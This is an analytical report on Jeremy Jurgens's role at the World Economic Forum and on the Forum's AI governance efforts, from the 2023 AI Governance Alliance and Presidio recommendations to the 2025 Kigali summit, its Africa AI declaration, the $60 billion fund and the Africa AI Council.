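# Jeremy Jurgens and the World Economic Forum's work on AI governance

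## Who Jeremy Jurgens is and what the Forum can do about AI

Jeremy Jurgens is a technology executive who joined the World Economic Forum in 1999 and later became a managing director. The Forum is a Geneva-based foundation that holds the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Jurgens headed its technology policy centre, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR). "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's term for the combined changes that artificial intelligence, robotics, biotechnology and related technologies are causing. C4IR supported the Forum's launch of the AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments, universities and civil society bodies, in June 2023. C4IR also linked a network of national technology centres.

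AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Parliaments can pass laws and regulators can fine companies, but the Forum has no legal power to compel anyone. What Jurgens could achieve there depended on who funds the Forum, what it can do without that power, and who else inside it was working on AI.

### What the Forum is and what it can do

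Companies fund most of the Forum's work through yearly contributions as members or partners. The World Economic Forum put these contributions at 247.7 million Swiss francs in its flagship report for 2021–22. It then had its headquarters in Geneva and offices in Beijing, New York, San Francisco, Tokyo and Mumbai.

The Forum's Board of Trustees oversees its work, and a Managing Board of senior staff runs it and reports to the trustees. According to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022), business leaders hold half the trustees' seats, leaders from international organisations and civil society hold the other half, and no trustee represents a personal or professional interest. By 2026 the balance leaned somewhat towards business, with 16 of the 28 trustees in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) holding senior posts in companies, counting Al Gore, the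 former US vice-president, who chairs an investment firm. The 16 include Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Julie Sweet, head of the consultancy Accenture, both of which sell AI products or services. Paula Ingabire, the technology minister of Rwanda, where the 2025 Global AI Summit on Africa took place, is also a trustee.

The trustees have real power over the organisation. In June 2026 the leadership around the two co-chairs, Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche, proposed to shrink the board and concentrate power among fewer people. The trustees rejected the proposal, as Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026) reported, and by August Hoffmann was seeking to strengthen the board instead.

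Klaus Schwab, who founded the Forum and led it for 55 years, resigned as chair and trustee in April 2025 (World Economic Forum, 2025). Børge Brende, the president and chief executive, stepped down in February 2026 over ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Fortune's *World Economic Forum head to resign over Epstein ties* (2026). The co-chairs named Alois Zwinggi as interim successor and reported that an outside review had found no additional concerns (World Economic Forum, *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink*). On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to a fellow trustee, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, who is to start in the second half of March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

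The Forum can work on AI in three ways, as it does on other subjects. It can bring ministers, executives, academics and campaigners together to discuss a topic it has chosen. It can publish reports and recommendations. It can also run pilots, in which a government or company tries out a draft policy or new technology on a small scale before deciding whether to go further. None of this is binding, so a company can ignore a Forum recommendation without being fined, and a government that likes one still has to pass its own law.

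The World Economic Forum's *Institutional update* (2024) reported that since 2015 the organisation had been changing from "a convening platform" into "the leading global institution for public-private cooperation". The change included moving executive responsibility from the founder to the president and the Managing Board, but it gave the Forum no authority over states or companies. The co-chairs have since described its role more modestly. On taking office in August 2025, Fink and Hoffmann (2025), in *Statement from Larry Fink and André Hoffmann*, called the Forum a potential "catalyst for cooperation". Their *Co-Chairs' statement*, which looks back on the year to mid-2026, gives a more accurate account of its powers, saying that it had "convened discussions" on several subjects, including AI governance.

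This way of working is usually called multistakeholder governance. Companies and civil society sit beside governments in bodies that make rules or guidance, either in place of treaties and laws or alongside them. In the World Trade Organization, by contrast, only governments negotiate, and the agreements they sign bind them. Supporters of the multistakeholder model argue that AI companies hold much of the technical knowledge and operate across borders, so guidance written without them would come late or prove unworkable. Critics answer that the model lets companies help write the rules for their own conduct, with no voters to answer to and no penalty if they disregard the result. Making a code voluntary does little harm if the code gives legislators a first draft of a law, but it may do a good deal of harm if the code persuades them that no law is necessary.

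### Jurgens's career

Jurgens studied economics and international relations at Claremont McKenna College and took a master's degree in education at Harvard. The World Economic Forum's profile of him lists three earlier employers: Microsoft, the outdoor clothing company Patagonia and the Japanese Ministry of Finance. A 2016 Forum release omits Patagonia and adds the US broadcaster National Public Radio. According to the release, his work at the ministry, the broadcaster and Microsoft was in education and technology. The Forum says only that all of this came before 1999.

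His first posts at the Forum are also hard to date. He held several senior directorships, overseeing two of the Forum's groups of younger companies, the Global Growth Companies and the Technology Pioneers. He then set up the Forum's Beijing office and served as its chief representative in China. We can date that move with some confidence to 2006, the year the office opened (World Economic Forum, 2022). The Forum says that opening the office made it the first international foundation legally recognized by the Chinese government. The office had more than 40 full-time staff by 2022.

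Jurgens also ran the annual meetings in Davos and in China and headed membership, according to Worth's profile *Chief Information and Interaction Officer, World Economic Forum*, which is named after the job he held by then. The profile also describes the launch of the Forum Academy, a series of online courses on the education platform edX meant to teach business leaders about technologies that could disrupt their industries.

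On 7 October 2016 the Forum announced that Jurgens had joined the Managing Board. He was still chief information and interaction officer, in charge of the Forum's technology and its networks of experts. The Forum calls him the architect of its Strategic Intelligence platform, an online service for following how global issues and industries affect one another. Its 2016 release describes the idea behind such tools as "hybrid intelligence", in which machine intelligence and networks of human experts together identify the most relevant connections among economies, industries and issues, and prominent thinkers add commentary. Jurgens seems to have first worked with AI at the Forum as part of a product for its members, some years before he worked on AI policy.

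Jurgens was also chief business officer, most likely at some point between late 2016 and 2024, though the Forum has given no dates for that post. The World Economic Forum (2014) announced in August 2014 that Murat Sönmez was taking the job, and Jurgens had a different title in October 2016. The World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance*, which covers 2024–25, lists Mirek Dušek as chief business officer.

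The Forum's profile fits that estimate, since it shows that Jurgens was already head of C4IR while he was in charge of the member and partner companies. It also lists him as responsible for all industry initiatives, the offices in China, India and Japan, and the Centre for Cybersecurity. For a time, then, one executive looked after the companies that fund the Forum and also ran the centre that worked on policy for their technologies, including AI. Even without any pressure from the companies, their concerns could have reached the centre sooner than anyone else's.

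The date Jurgens took over C4IR is not public. He was a managing director on the Managing Board in June 2022, he headed the centre when the alliance began a year later, and in 2024–25 he still headed it, along with cybersecurity. He did not always run the centre alone. According to the World Economic Forum's *Sebastian Buckup*, Buckup was for a time co-head of C4IR and oversaw its network of affiliated centres, its communities of innovators and its "deep tech" units. Buckup therefore shares responsibility for the national centres. AI was also only one of Jurgens's subjects, and the articles under his Forum profile include pieces on quantum technology, low-carbon steel and industrial clusters.

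### Who was responsible for AI

C4IR supported the alliance at its launch, but by 2025–26 a separate Centre for AI Excellence, led by Cathy Li, was running it. Jurgens continued to lead C4IR, which the Forum renamed the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation. The Forum's leadership lists for the two most recent years show the changes in title.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Jurgens (Managing Board) | Managing director, C4IR and Centre for Cybersecurity | Managing director, no field given |
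| Stephan Mergenthaler (managing director) | Chief technology officer and head of artificial intelligence | Chief technology officer |
| Cathy Li (Executive Committee) | Head of AI, data and metaverse | Head, Centre for AI Excellence |

So even in 2024–25, the managing director with AI in his title was Mergenthaler, not Jurgens. The Forum has not made public whether Li's centre reported to Jurgens, but it could have. Akshay Joshi is head of the Centre for Cybersecurity in the 2025–26 list, and HiCue Speakers' *Jeremy Jurgen*, a speakers' bureau page that misspells the surname, says Jurgens led that centre along with Frontier Technologies and Innovation. A head of centre could evidently work under a managing director. But Li might equally have reported to Mergenthaler, given his earlier title, or directly to the president.

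Jurgens shared some responsibility for Li's centre, whatever the reporting line was. The World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance* gives the Managing Board "collective executive responsibility for the Forum", so Jurgens, as a member, answered jointly for all of its work, including the parts that Li ran. This is a reason to count the alliance's later output as the Forum's own, but not to treat Li's statements or the alliance's reports as evidence of what Jurgens personally thought.

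Some of the Forum's AI work stayed outside the new centre. In October 2026 the Forum published *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* as part of the work of its Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation. Two outside academics, Öykü Işık of Arizona State University and Vanessa Evers of the Dutch research institute CWI, argue in the article that drones, self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots erase the old boundary between a software fault and a physical danger. The article combines the subjects of the two centres that Jurgens had led, though he may no longer have been at the Forum when it came out.

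### Jurgens's present position

Sources conflict on whether Jurgens still works for the Forum. The Forum's annual report of 1 September 2026 lists him on the Managing Board, with Dušek, Gim Huay Neo and Saadia Zahidi, under Zwinggi as president. But by July 2026 HiCue Speakers was advertising him as a "former" managing director who had overseen the Forum's innovation centres "until recently". Neither the Forum nor Jurgens appears to have commented publicly on a departure.

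A later document supports the bureau's version. As of 22 November 2026, *私たちのリーダーシップとガバナンス*, the Japanese edition of the World Economic Forum's leadership page, did not list Jurgens among the managing directors. It named only Dušek and Neo as members of the Managing Board alongside Zwinggi. Zahidi was also missing, which suggests that the Forum had revised the list rather than left Jurgens out by mistake.

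The annual report may describe an earlier date. The Forum's report for 2021–22, published that September, listed the members of both boards as of 30 June. If the Forum did the same in 2026, Jurgens was still on the Managing Board at the end of June and left at about that time, and the report and the bureau's page are both correct. The Forum has not confirmed this. Jurgens had most probably left by late November 2026, perhaps as early as the summer, but the reason and the exact date are not public.

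## The AI Governance Alliance, from the 2023 recommendations to the AI Global Alliance

The AI Governance Alliance was at least the third AI group that the Forum had formed in four years. The Forum formed a Global AI Council in 2019, with Brad Smith of Microsoft among its members. In 2021 it launched the Global AI Action Alliance with more than 100 participating organisations. VentureBeat reported that the alliance's steering committee included the chief executive of IBM, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and UNESCO. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that supports AI and data projects, funded the alliance with $500,000. The foundation's president, Vilas Dhar, told Devex, a news site on international development, that he would judge the alliance's success partly by whether it produced concrete projects in its first year. When the Forum announced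 the AI Governance Alliance two years later, it did not mention the older alliance by name.

### The April 2023 summit and the Presidio Recommendations

The new alliance grew out of a summit on generative AI that the Forum held with the non-profit AI Commons from 26 to 28 April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's public release. Over 100 people came to C4IR's offices in the Presidio, a former army base in San Francisco. Klaus Schwab, then the Forum's chair, called for action "before the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Business, Academia and Government Collaborate on Generative AI Development* (2023).

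The participants agreed on 30 recommendations, which the World Economic Forum published in June as the *Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023). Sixteen are about responsible development and release, five about open innovation and international collaboration, and nine about social progress, which includes AI literacy and access for developing countries.

The participants asked developers to use red teams, which are groups that deliberately look for a system's weaknesses, from a model's design through to its release. Red team members should come from varied backgrounds so that they notice different faults. The participants also wanted companies to start planning a model's public release while they were still designing it, so that they could find and reduce risks along the way. They held that people should know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and that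 AI providers should build ways to show this, such as watermarks.

Recommendation 13 is the most demanding. It calls for a step-by-step review of AI models before and after they go on sale, similar to the checks in clinical trials or car manufacturing, run by an independent auditor or international agency. It also lists certification or licensing as options. Licensing would let an outside body keep a product off the market, so it is hard to dismiss this recommendation as companies writing easy rules for themselves. But many of the others are vague. Under Recommendation 3, for example, developers would only have to take part in discussions about values when designing AI models. The list also sets no deadlines, and no government or company appears to have adopted all of it.

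Six of the eight members of the summit's steering committee worked for technology companies, three of them at Meta, two at Google and one at Sony. The other two were academics, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania. Officials from Singapore, Denmark, Brazil and the United States also contributed, but the published list of contributors includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cathy Li and three of her colleagues at the Forum wrote the document. Jurgens is not listed as a contributor, although he headed the centre that hosted the event.

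### The launch and the June 2023 article

The Forum launched the alliance on 15 June 2023. In the World Economic Forum (2023) release, Jurgens called it "a significant stride towards responsible and ethical advancements in generative AI technology" and said developers should keep an "unwavering focus on societal progress and human-centric principles". The four outside supporters who also gave statements were all technology company executives, from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM.

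Jurgens explained the reasons for the alliance more fully in *We must come together to ensure an AI future*, an article he wrote with Li the same month (Li and Jurgens, 2023). They listed risks of generative AI including job losses, malicious use and misalignment with human values, meaning that an AI system pursues aims that differ from what people want. They also mentioned fears of a technological singularity, which they defined as "a hypothetical future in which technology becomes uncontrollable", but did not say how likely they thought it was. They also discussed unequal access to AI, ownership of ideas, and a tension between multilingual models and "sovereign" models in national languages.

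The United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others had proposed principles for AI, and Li and Jurgens called these efforts promising but insufficient on their own. Their main argument was that generative AI was developing so fast and reaching so widely that governments and companies had to work on it together across borders. This is a reasonable argument for consulting companies, but Li and Jurgens gave no example of something that the UN or the OECD had tried and failed to do. The G7's Hiroshima process, one of the efforts they listed, was only about a month old. The speed of AI development also does not establish that the Forum is the right host.

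The article gave the alliance three aims:

- **Safe systems and technologies.** Developers should agree on terms and benchmarks, make systems traceable and evaluate them thoroughly.
- **Sustainable applications and transformation.** Business and government leaders should learn how to use generative AI effectively, address its biases and be open about how they use it.
- **Resilient governance and regulation.** The alliance should work with policymakers on ethical frameworks and on regulatory measures specific to generative AI.

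The alliance set up a working group for each of these aims. Li and Jurgens both signed the article, so we can attribute its position to Jurgens, but not the wording of any particular sentence.

### What the alliance produced

The alliance met in San Francisco in November 2023 for an AI Governance Summit. Jurgens opened the summit, and the World Economic Forum transcript of his remarks gives his clearest account of why the alliance existed. He said the experts at the April meeting had shown how little even they understood about how to guide, control or govern the technology. He also wanted its benefits to reach countries that could not train their own models.

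The participants called for a robust international framework and for wider access to data, cloud services and computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). The release names no company or government that made a specific commitment. A participant's account, Brookings' *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023), also describes calls to talk more about AI's benefits and to regulate its applications instead of the technology itself. Regulating applications would suit companies that build general-purpose models, since it would move much of the legal burden to the businesses that use them.

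#### The three papers of January 2024

In January 2024 the alliance released one paper from each working group. The paper on applications advises business leaders to evaluate each use of generative AI separately, and the governance paper recommends that governments coordinate their standards to avoid fragmented rules. The safety group's paper, *Presidio AI Framework* (World Economic Forum, 2024), is the most technical and is mainly for companies that build and adapt models.

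The framework divides responsibility among four groups. Model creators build and release a generative model, and model adapters tailor it to a particular task. Model users work with it directly through the creator's interface, while application users reach it through a product built on it. The framework also places safeguards at different phases of the model's life and states their limits openly.

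| Phase | Who acts | Examples of safeguards | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Model creator | Red teaming; training on human ratings of the model's answers | Red teams may miss unknown risks; ratings can add new biases |
| Release | Model creator | Documentation of data and design; restrictions on use | Companies also want to protect trade secrets; licences lack common standards |
| Adaptation | Model adapter | Checks for declining performance; watermarks | People can remove watermarks or paraphrase the text |

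The guiding idea is to "shift left", a term from software engineering for testing a product earlier in its development. In some countries, for example, people can demand that a company delete their personal information from a model. Deleting it after training may require retraining the model, and a company that has only adapted the model will struggle to stop the information from surfacing. The model's creator can deal with the problem more cheaply and safely at the start.

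The framework also compares five degrees of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders can inspect or misuse an open model more easily, and its creator has less control over what they do. The working group did not recommend one degree of access over the others, and it left government regulation to the governance paper. It promised a fuller list of safeguards and a checklist for applying them. Neither appears as a separate publication in the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*, which covers the alliance's work up to mid-2026.

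The World Economic Forum (2024) published the papers with supportive statements from ministers in the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, called his country's work with the alliance "instrumental", and Paula Ingabire used her statement to announce a summit on AI in Africa. Neither minister said their government would adopt any of the three papers. IBM's vice-chairman also praised the series, which IBM had helped to write.

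#### Advice to governments and companies, 2024 and 2025

The alliance addressed governments in the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), which its governance group wrote with Accenture. The report recommends that governments check whether existing laws on privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition already cover generative AI before they write new ones or create new authorities. They should settle questions such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted work and who is liable when a model causes harm. The report also recommends that governments involve companies, universities and civil society, and prepare for later developments by hiring AI experts and running exercises on possible futures.

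The 2024 report is more cautious than Recommendation 13 of 2023. The summit's participants had suggested an international agency and licences, whereas the report advises governments to weigh the trade-offs of giving authority to one dedicated agency. In their foreword, Li and Accenture's Arnab Chakraborty wrote that the alliance had become a "sounding board for policy-makers", but they did not name any government that had used its advice. No government seems to have announced since then that it follows the framework.

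A year later the alliance published *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), again with Accenture. The playbook contains nine "plays", each with separate actions for companies and governments. It advises companies to appoint and reward AI governance leaders, manage risks according to context, and be open about their practices and how they respond to incidents. It advises governments to make their goals clear and encourage companies to meet them, perhaps through tax incentives or preference in public contracts.

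The playbook uses a survey by Accenture and Stanford University to argue that companies need this help. In 2025, 81 per cent of the 1,500 companies surveyed were in the two lowest of four stages of responsible AI, and less than 1 per cent were in the highest. The year before, 86 per cent of 1,000 companies were in the two lowest stages. The need may well be real, but Accenture has an interest in finding it, because it sells AI services and its head is one of the Forum's trustees.

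The playbook describes what several organisations were already doing. The Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica had tried out an AI office and an ethics group, and Dubai had created a seal for businesses whose claims about their AI have passed an official check. The alliance drew ideas from these organisations, and the playbook does not present them as adopters of its advice. The World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025) quotes praise from an official in Qatar's technology ministry and an executive at the technology company Cognizant, but both belonged to the working group, and neither said their organisation had put the playbook into practice.

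By then much of the alliance's work was about helping companies use AI. In January 2025 it had launched nine reports on AI in different industries. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing AI Transformation* (2025) describes them as a roadmap for businesses and governments to "adopt and scale" the technology. The alliance also continued to work on governance. In May 2026, it and the consultancy Capgemini proposed a profile that a company could draw up for each AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) it deploys. The profile would record what the agent can do and what it has permission to do. Companies could apply this more directly than most of the 2023 recommendations, though none is yet known to have adopted it.

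### Members and the new name

The alliance has grown, but the Forum's figures for its size differ. In January 2024 Li put it at more than 250 people from over 200 organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Closing the AI Access Gap* (2024), a machine-made summary of a press conference. The September 2025 playbook gives over 650 members. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, which runs to June 2026, gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while the Forum's *AI Global Alliance* gives over 1,200 individual members and 600 organisations. The Forum may have counted in different ways or updated the pages at different times. The number of organisations has probably at least doubled since early 2024.

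The same two pages use the new name, the AI Global Alliance. The Forum was still using the old name in September 2025, and it does not seem to have announced or explained the change. Its timeline lists the June 2023 launch under the new name.

The change of name matches a change in the alliance's work. At the launch, the Forum said the alliance would give guidance on responsible design, development and deployment of AI. It now says the alliance "drives the global adoption" of transparent and accountable AI. The alliance has seven workstreams, up from three. One covers governance and regulation, and another covers technical safeguards for advanced systems. The other five cover industrial use, AI-first companies, national competitiveness, energy and a recognition programme for successful AI projects.

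### Criticism of the model and the case for it

Harris Gleckman, an analyst of global governance, set out the main objections to the Forum's approach in 2016, seven years before the alliance existed. Governments in the UN follow agreed rules about who represents a country and how it votes. Gleckman argued in openDemocracy's *Multi-stakeholder governance* that multistakeholder bodies have no such common rules. He also argued that the organiser chooses the members and tends to leave out people who are likely to disagree or to lose from the result. Companies can afford to take part more fully than campaigners can, and whoever defines a problem can define it so that a market solution looks best.

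All seven project fellows credited in the alliance's Presidio AI Framework worked for IBM, which sells generative AI. Of the 61 people in the working group that commented on drafts, roughly 40 came from companies and none from a ministry or regulator. The group did include AI safety specialists from the Future of Life Institute and the University of California, Berkeley. The alliance's partners did more than advise. When the Technical University of Munich announced that one of its professors had joined, it described the alliance as "led together with IBM and Accenture as knowledge partners".

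The largest public protest against the Forum's model came in 2019, after the Forum signed a partnership with the United Nations on the UN's development goals. More than 400 organisations eventually signed an open letter, published by the research and campaigning institute TNI, asking the UN Secretary-General to end the agreement. They called the partnership "a form of corporate capture" and warned that executives would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN bodies. In a Common Dreams (2019) report on the letter, Gleckman argued that closer ties between the UN and executives left scientists, educators and civil society with less influence.

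Criticism of the alliance itself is hard to find, but other writers have made related arguments about AI bodies in general. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that participants in such bodies mostly select themselves and that their conclusions "may thus only have a weak claim to democratic legitimacy". A 2026 article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that civil society has not gained meaningful influence over decisions at governments' international AI summits, even though the summits' declarations endorse multistakeholder participation.

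The best case for the alliance starts from the division of labour that Li and Jurgens described in June 2023. Companies know how the systems work, governments have the power to make rules, and civil society can say what the rules should achieve. Some civil society groups accept this arrangement. *Regulating Reality* (2025) studied the Partnership on AI, a similar body that technology companies founded in 2016. It found that most of the partners are civil society organisations, and that many of them seek to work with industry because it improves the technical quality of their own work.

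Advice can also matter without being binding. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for global AI rules, credits C4IR with "substantial real impact" on policy and industry practice through pilot projects with governments, but accepts that C4IR could never be a regulator. This finding is harder to apply to the alliance, which has mainly produced reports and meetings.

Gleckman's own reasoning gives the alliance a better defence, because he was much less worried about groups that advise governments than about groups that take over a problem from them. The alliance has only ever given advice. It did not prevent binding law either, since the European Union's AI Act came into force while the alliance was at work. The charge that it replaces governments is therefore weak. There is a stronger case that companies have too much say in its advice, because the Forum relies on them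 for money, members and co-authors.

Jurgens does not appear to have replied directly to Gleckman, the signatories of the 2019 letter or any other critic. The closest he came was the June 2023 article, in which he and Li did not discuss how the Forum chooses the alliance's members or what should happen when a member's commercial interests conflict with good guidance.

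## National technology centres and the 2025 Kigali summit

Many of the national centres linked to the Forum belong to governments, which, unlike the Forum, can pass laws. The first C4IR opened in San Francisco in 2017, and centres in Japan and India soon followed, according to the World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025). By June 2026 the network had 24 centres in 18 countries and no longer included Japan's.

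### How the network works

A ministry, public agency or university hosts most centres, but the Forum itself hosts India's national centre. Rwanda's ministry for information and communications technology (ICT) hosts C4IR Rwanda, which opened in 2020, and Imperial College hosts a London centre that opened in January 2026. The centres are independent members of the network and can draw on the Forum's experts and advice and use its name alongside their own.

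The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) names the hosts but gives no budgets. The hosts and their local partners probably pay for most of the work. In Telangana, India, for example, the state government covered 85 per cent of the cost of a training programme that the local centre designed.

In the model's basic form, the Forum gathers companies, officials and researchers to draft guidance on a technology. A national centre then adapts the draft to local conditions and tests it, and other countries can use the results. The host government decides whether any of the guidance should become law.

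Much of the centres' recent work does not follow this pattern. C4IR Serbia, which the government's IT office hosts, coordinated the replacement of paper sick-leave forms with an electronic system. It consulted more than 500 people and organisations on the law the change required, and the Forum estimates the savings for employers at $7.5 million to $18 million a year. This is a more concrete result than anything the AI Governance Alliance has produced. But the Serbian state supplied the legal power, and it is hard to tell what the Forum added. The centres also reported their own results to the Forum.

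Jurgens headed the parent centre, but Sebastian Buckup oversaw the network for a time. The 2026 report lists Jurgens only as a contributor. Another managing director, Maroun Kairouz, signed its foreword with Manju George, the network's head of strategy.

### The health chatbot pilot in Rwanda

Rwanda's test of guidance for health chatbots shows how a draft moves through the network. More health services began to use chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Forum assembled a group to write rules for using them responsibly. The Forum published them as *Chatbots RESET* in December 2020. The principles cover safety, efficacy, data protection, explainability and accountability, among other things.

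The pilot took place in November 2021 with a tool from the British company Babylon Health, according to HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022). Nurses at the medical call centres run by Babyl, Babylon's Rwandan service, used the tool for triage, judging how urgent a patient's problem was and what care the patient needed.

The Forum published its report on the pilot, *Chatbots RESET Framework*, in March 2022. It called the principles "soft governance", meaning voluntary guidance that a country can use while its regulation of medical AI lags behind. It presented them as a way to adopt the technology quickly while using it responsibly.

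The reported results are favourable but limited. *Our Work Driving Efficiency in Rwandan Health Centers*, a web page that promotes Babyl's work, cites the Forum as reporting that the service handled over 4,000 consultations a day and that the tool helped nurses make quicker decisions. The number of consultations reflects the size of the call centres, not the effect of the AI. Quicker decisions are useful where nurses are scarce, but they could still be wrong, and safety and efficacy were among the principles being tested.

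Babylon collapsed in 2023, and Rwanda does not appear to have made the principles binding. Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics* describes a later plan to test AI tools for triage and medical records in the country's clinics. Rwanda has roughly one health worker per 1,000 patients. There is no sign that this trial uses the Forum's principles.

The pilot probably began before Jurgens headed the network. The earliest date he is known to have led it is June 2023, more than a year after the report on the pilot came out. The pilot is therefore evidence of how the network operates, but not of what Jurgens achieved.

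### The summit and its speakers

C4IR Rwanda and the country's ICT ministry hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025, in collaboration with the Forum. Its theme was how AI could create work for Africa's young population. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* put attendance at over 1,000, while the Forum later counted more than 2,000 delegates of almost 100 nationalities.

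Rwanda had its own reasons to hold the summit. Six months earlier, Crystal Rugege, who runs C4IR Rwanda, told Brookings (2024) that the centre wanted to pilot AI in health and agriculture and attract talented people from across Africa. She also said conferences and exhibitions were one of Rwanda's fastest-growing industries.

Jurgens called for urgent investment in four areas, as Tih (2025), in *Africa’s Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit*, reported:

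- talent development
- computing infrastructure
- datasets in local languages
- energy to power data centres

He described them as crucial to AI-driven growth. Tih's report paraphrases him in two sentences, and no transcript or fuller account seems to be public, so we do not know whether Jurgens gave amounts, ranked the four areas or said who should pay.

His list is sensible. According to CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5 per cent of the region's AI talent has the computing power that complex tasks require. But the list is uncontroversial, and it leaves out points that Africans made at the summit.

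Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, told the opening session that Africa should first "go back to the drawing board and build a strong foundation for connectivity". Better data centres will do little for people who cannot get online. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, said that Rwanda's national AI policy and its ethical guidelines let the country encourage innovation while dealing with bias and discrimination.

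Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, said African countries needed "clarity on what they want to do with AI" before they entered international partnerships, so that they could collaborate without compromising their sovereignty. Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, called for Africans to help define the rules for AI, according to The New Times' *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI summit*. Jurgens's four priorities, as Tih reported them, do not specify who would own the data centres and the data, so a foreign company could supply all four.

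Ingabire, whose department co-hosted the summit, is also a trustee of the Forum, the summit's international partner. Kagame chairs the board of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, companies and development bodies that later appointed the council described below. These ties probably made the summit easier to organise. They also mean that several of the people who announced its plans had an interest in calling those plans a success.

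### The declaration

The summit ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, dated 4 April 2025. Qhala, a technology company, facilitated work on it with Smart Africa and C4IR Rwanda, and the Gates Foundation supported the launch, according to TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025). The preamble cites the African Union's AI strategy, UN agreements and the government summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It does not mention the Forum or its alliance, although C4IR Rwanda is a Forum-linked centre.

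Sources disagree on how many countries signed. The text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa as signatories, which matches TechArena's total of 54. The Democratic Republic of Congo, then in conflict with Rwanda, is not on the list.

The signatories promised to work on talent, data, computing, markets, investment and governance. Three of Jurgens's four priorities closely or partly match these areas.

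| Jurgens's priority | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI education for young people, stronger PhD programmes, AI literacy for citizens |
| Computing infrastructure | Regional data centres joined by a fast network, with affordable access for universities and start-ups |
| Local-language data | Open datasets for health, farming, education and climate, with no mention of languages |
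| Energy | Computing with a "minimal carbon footprint", but nothing on electricity supply |

The overlap does not show that Jurgens influenced the text, since anyone writing such a list would probably include talent, data and computing. The missing commitment on electricity matters more, because the regional data centres cannot run without power.

The declaration also calls for governments to favour African suppliers when buying AI, under an "Africa-first" approach, and for safeguards on privacy, transparency and human rights. It sets no deadlines or penalties and, like the Presidio Recommendations, depends on each government choosing to act.

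### What had been paid, built or appointed by late 2026

#### The $60 billion fund

The signatories declared that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. It would pay for infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. According to an analysis on allAfrica, the fund aimed to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030.

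Nine months later the fund was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising the money. The article was out of date on the Africa AI Council, whose members had already been named, but no later evidence contradicts its account of the fund. No government, bank or foundation is known to have paid into it by early December 2026.

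Raising the money was always going to be difficult. Public debt across Africa averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Donors from outside Africa could have provided some of the money, but Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, noted that European and North American development agencies were largely absent from the summit, which she linked to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo.

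The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. In October, UNDP (2026) reported that the two were trying to move it "from launch to delivery". *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort. Neither plan has a known link to the Kigali fund. Adesina would have had less reason to propose a new fund if the Kigali fund had been working.

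#### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa had begun setting up the council before the summit, and in February 2025 it planned to unveil the 15 members in Kigali, as TechAfrica News (2025) reported. At the summit, however, the signatories only endorsed the idea, and Smart Africa did not name the members until November.

Seven of the 15 members are ministers, including Ingabire and Tijani. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) calls the other eight "independent", though four of them work for Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange and the AI company InstaDeep. The usual objection to multistakeholder bodies applies here too. None of the 15 works for the Forum, though Ingabire is one of its trustees. The council makes recommendations, so it cannot bind governments either.

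The Africa AI Council first met in person in March 2026, at a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, reported progress on coordinating policy and training but no specific decisions. The council now has six working groups. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the non-profit Digital Impact Alliance launched a group of experts to help the working groups with short projects, each on a single question. The two organisations gave no dates for the first projects, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

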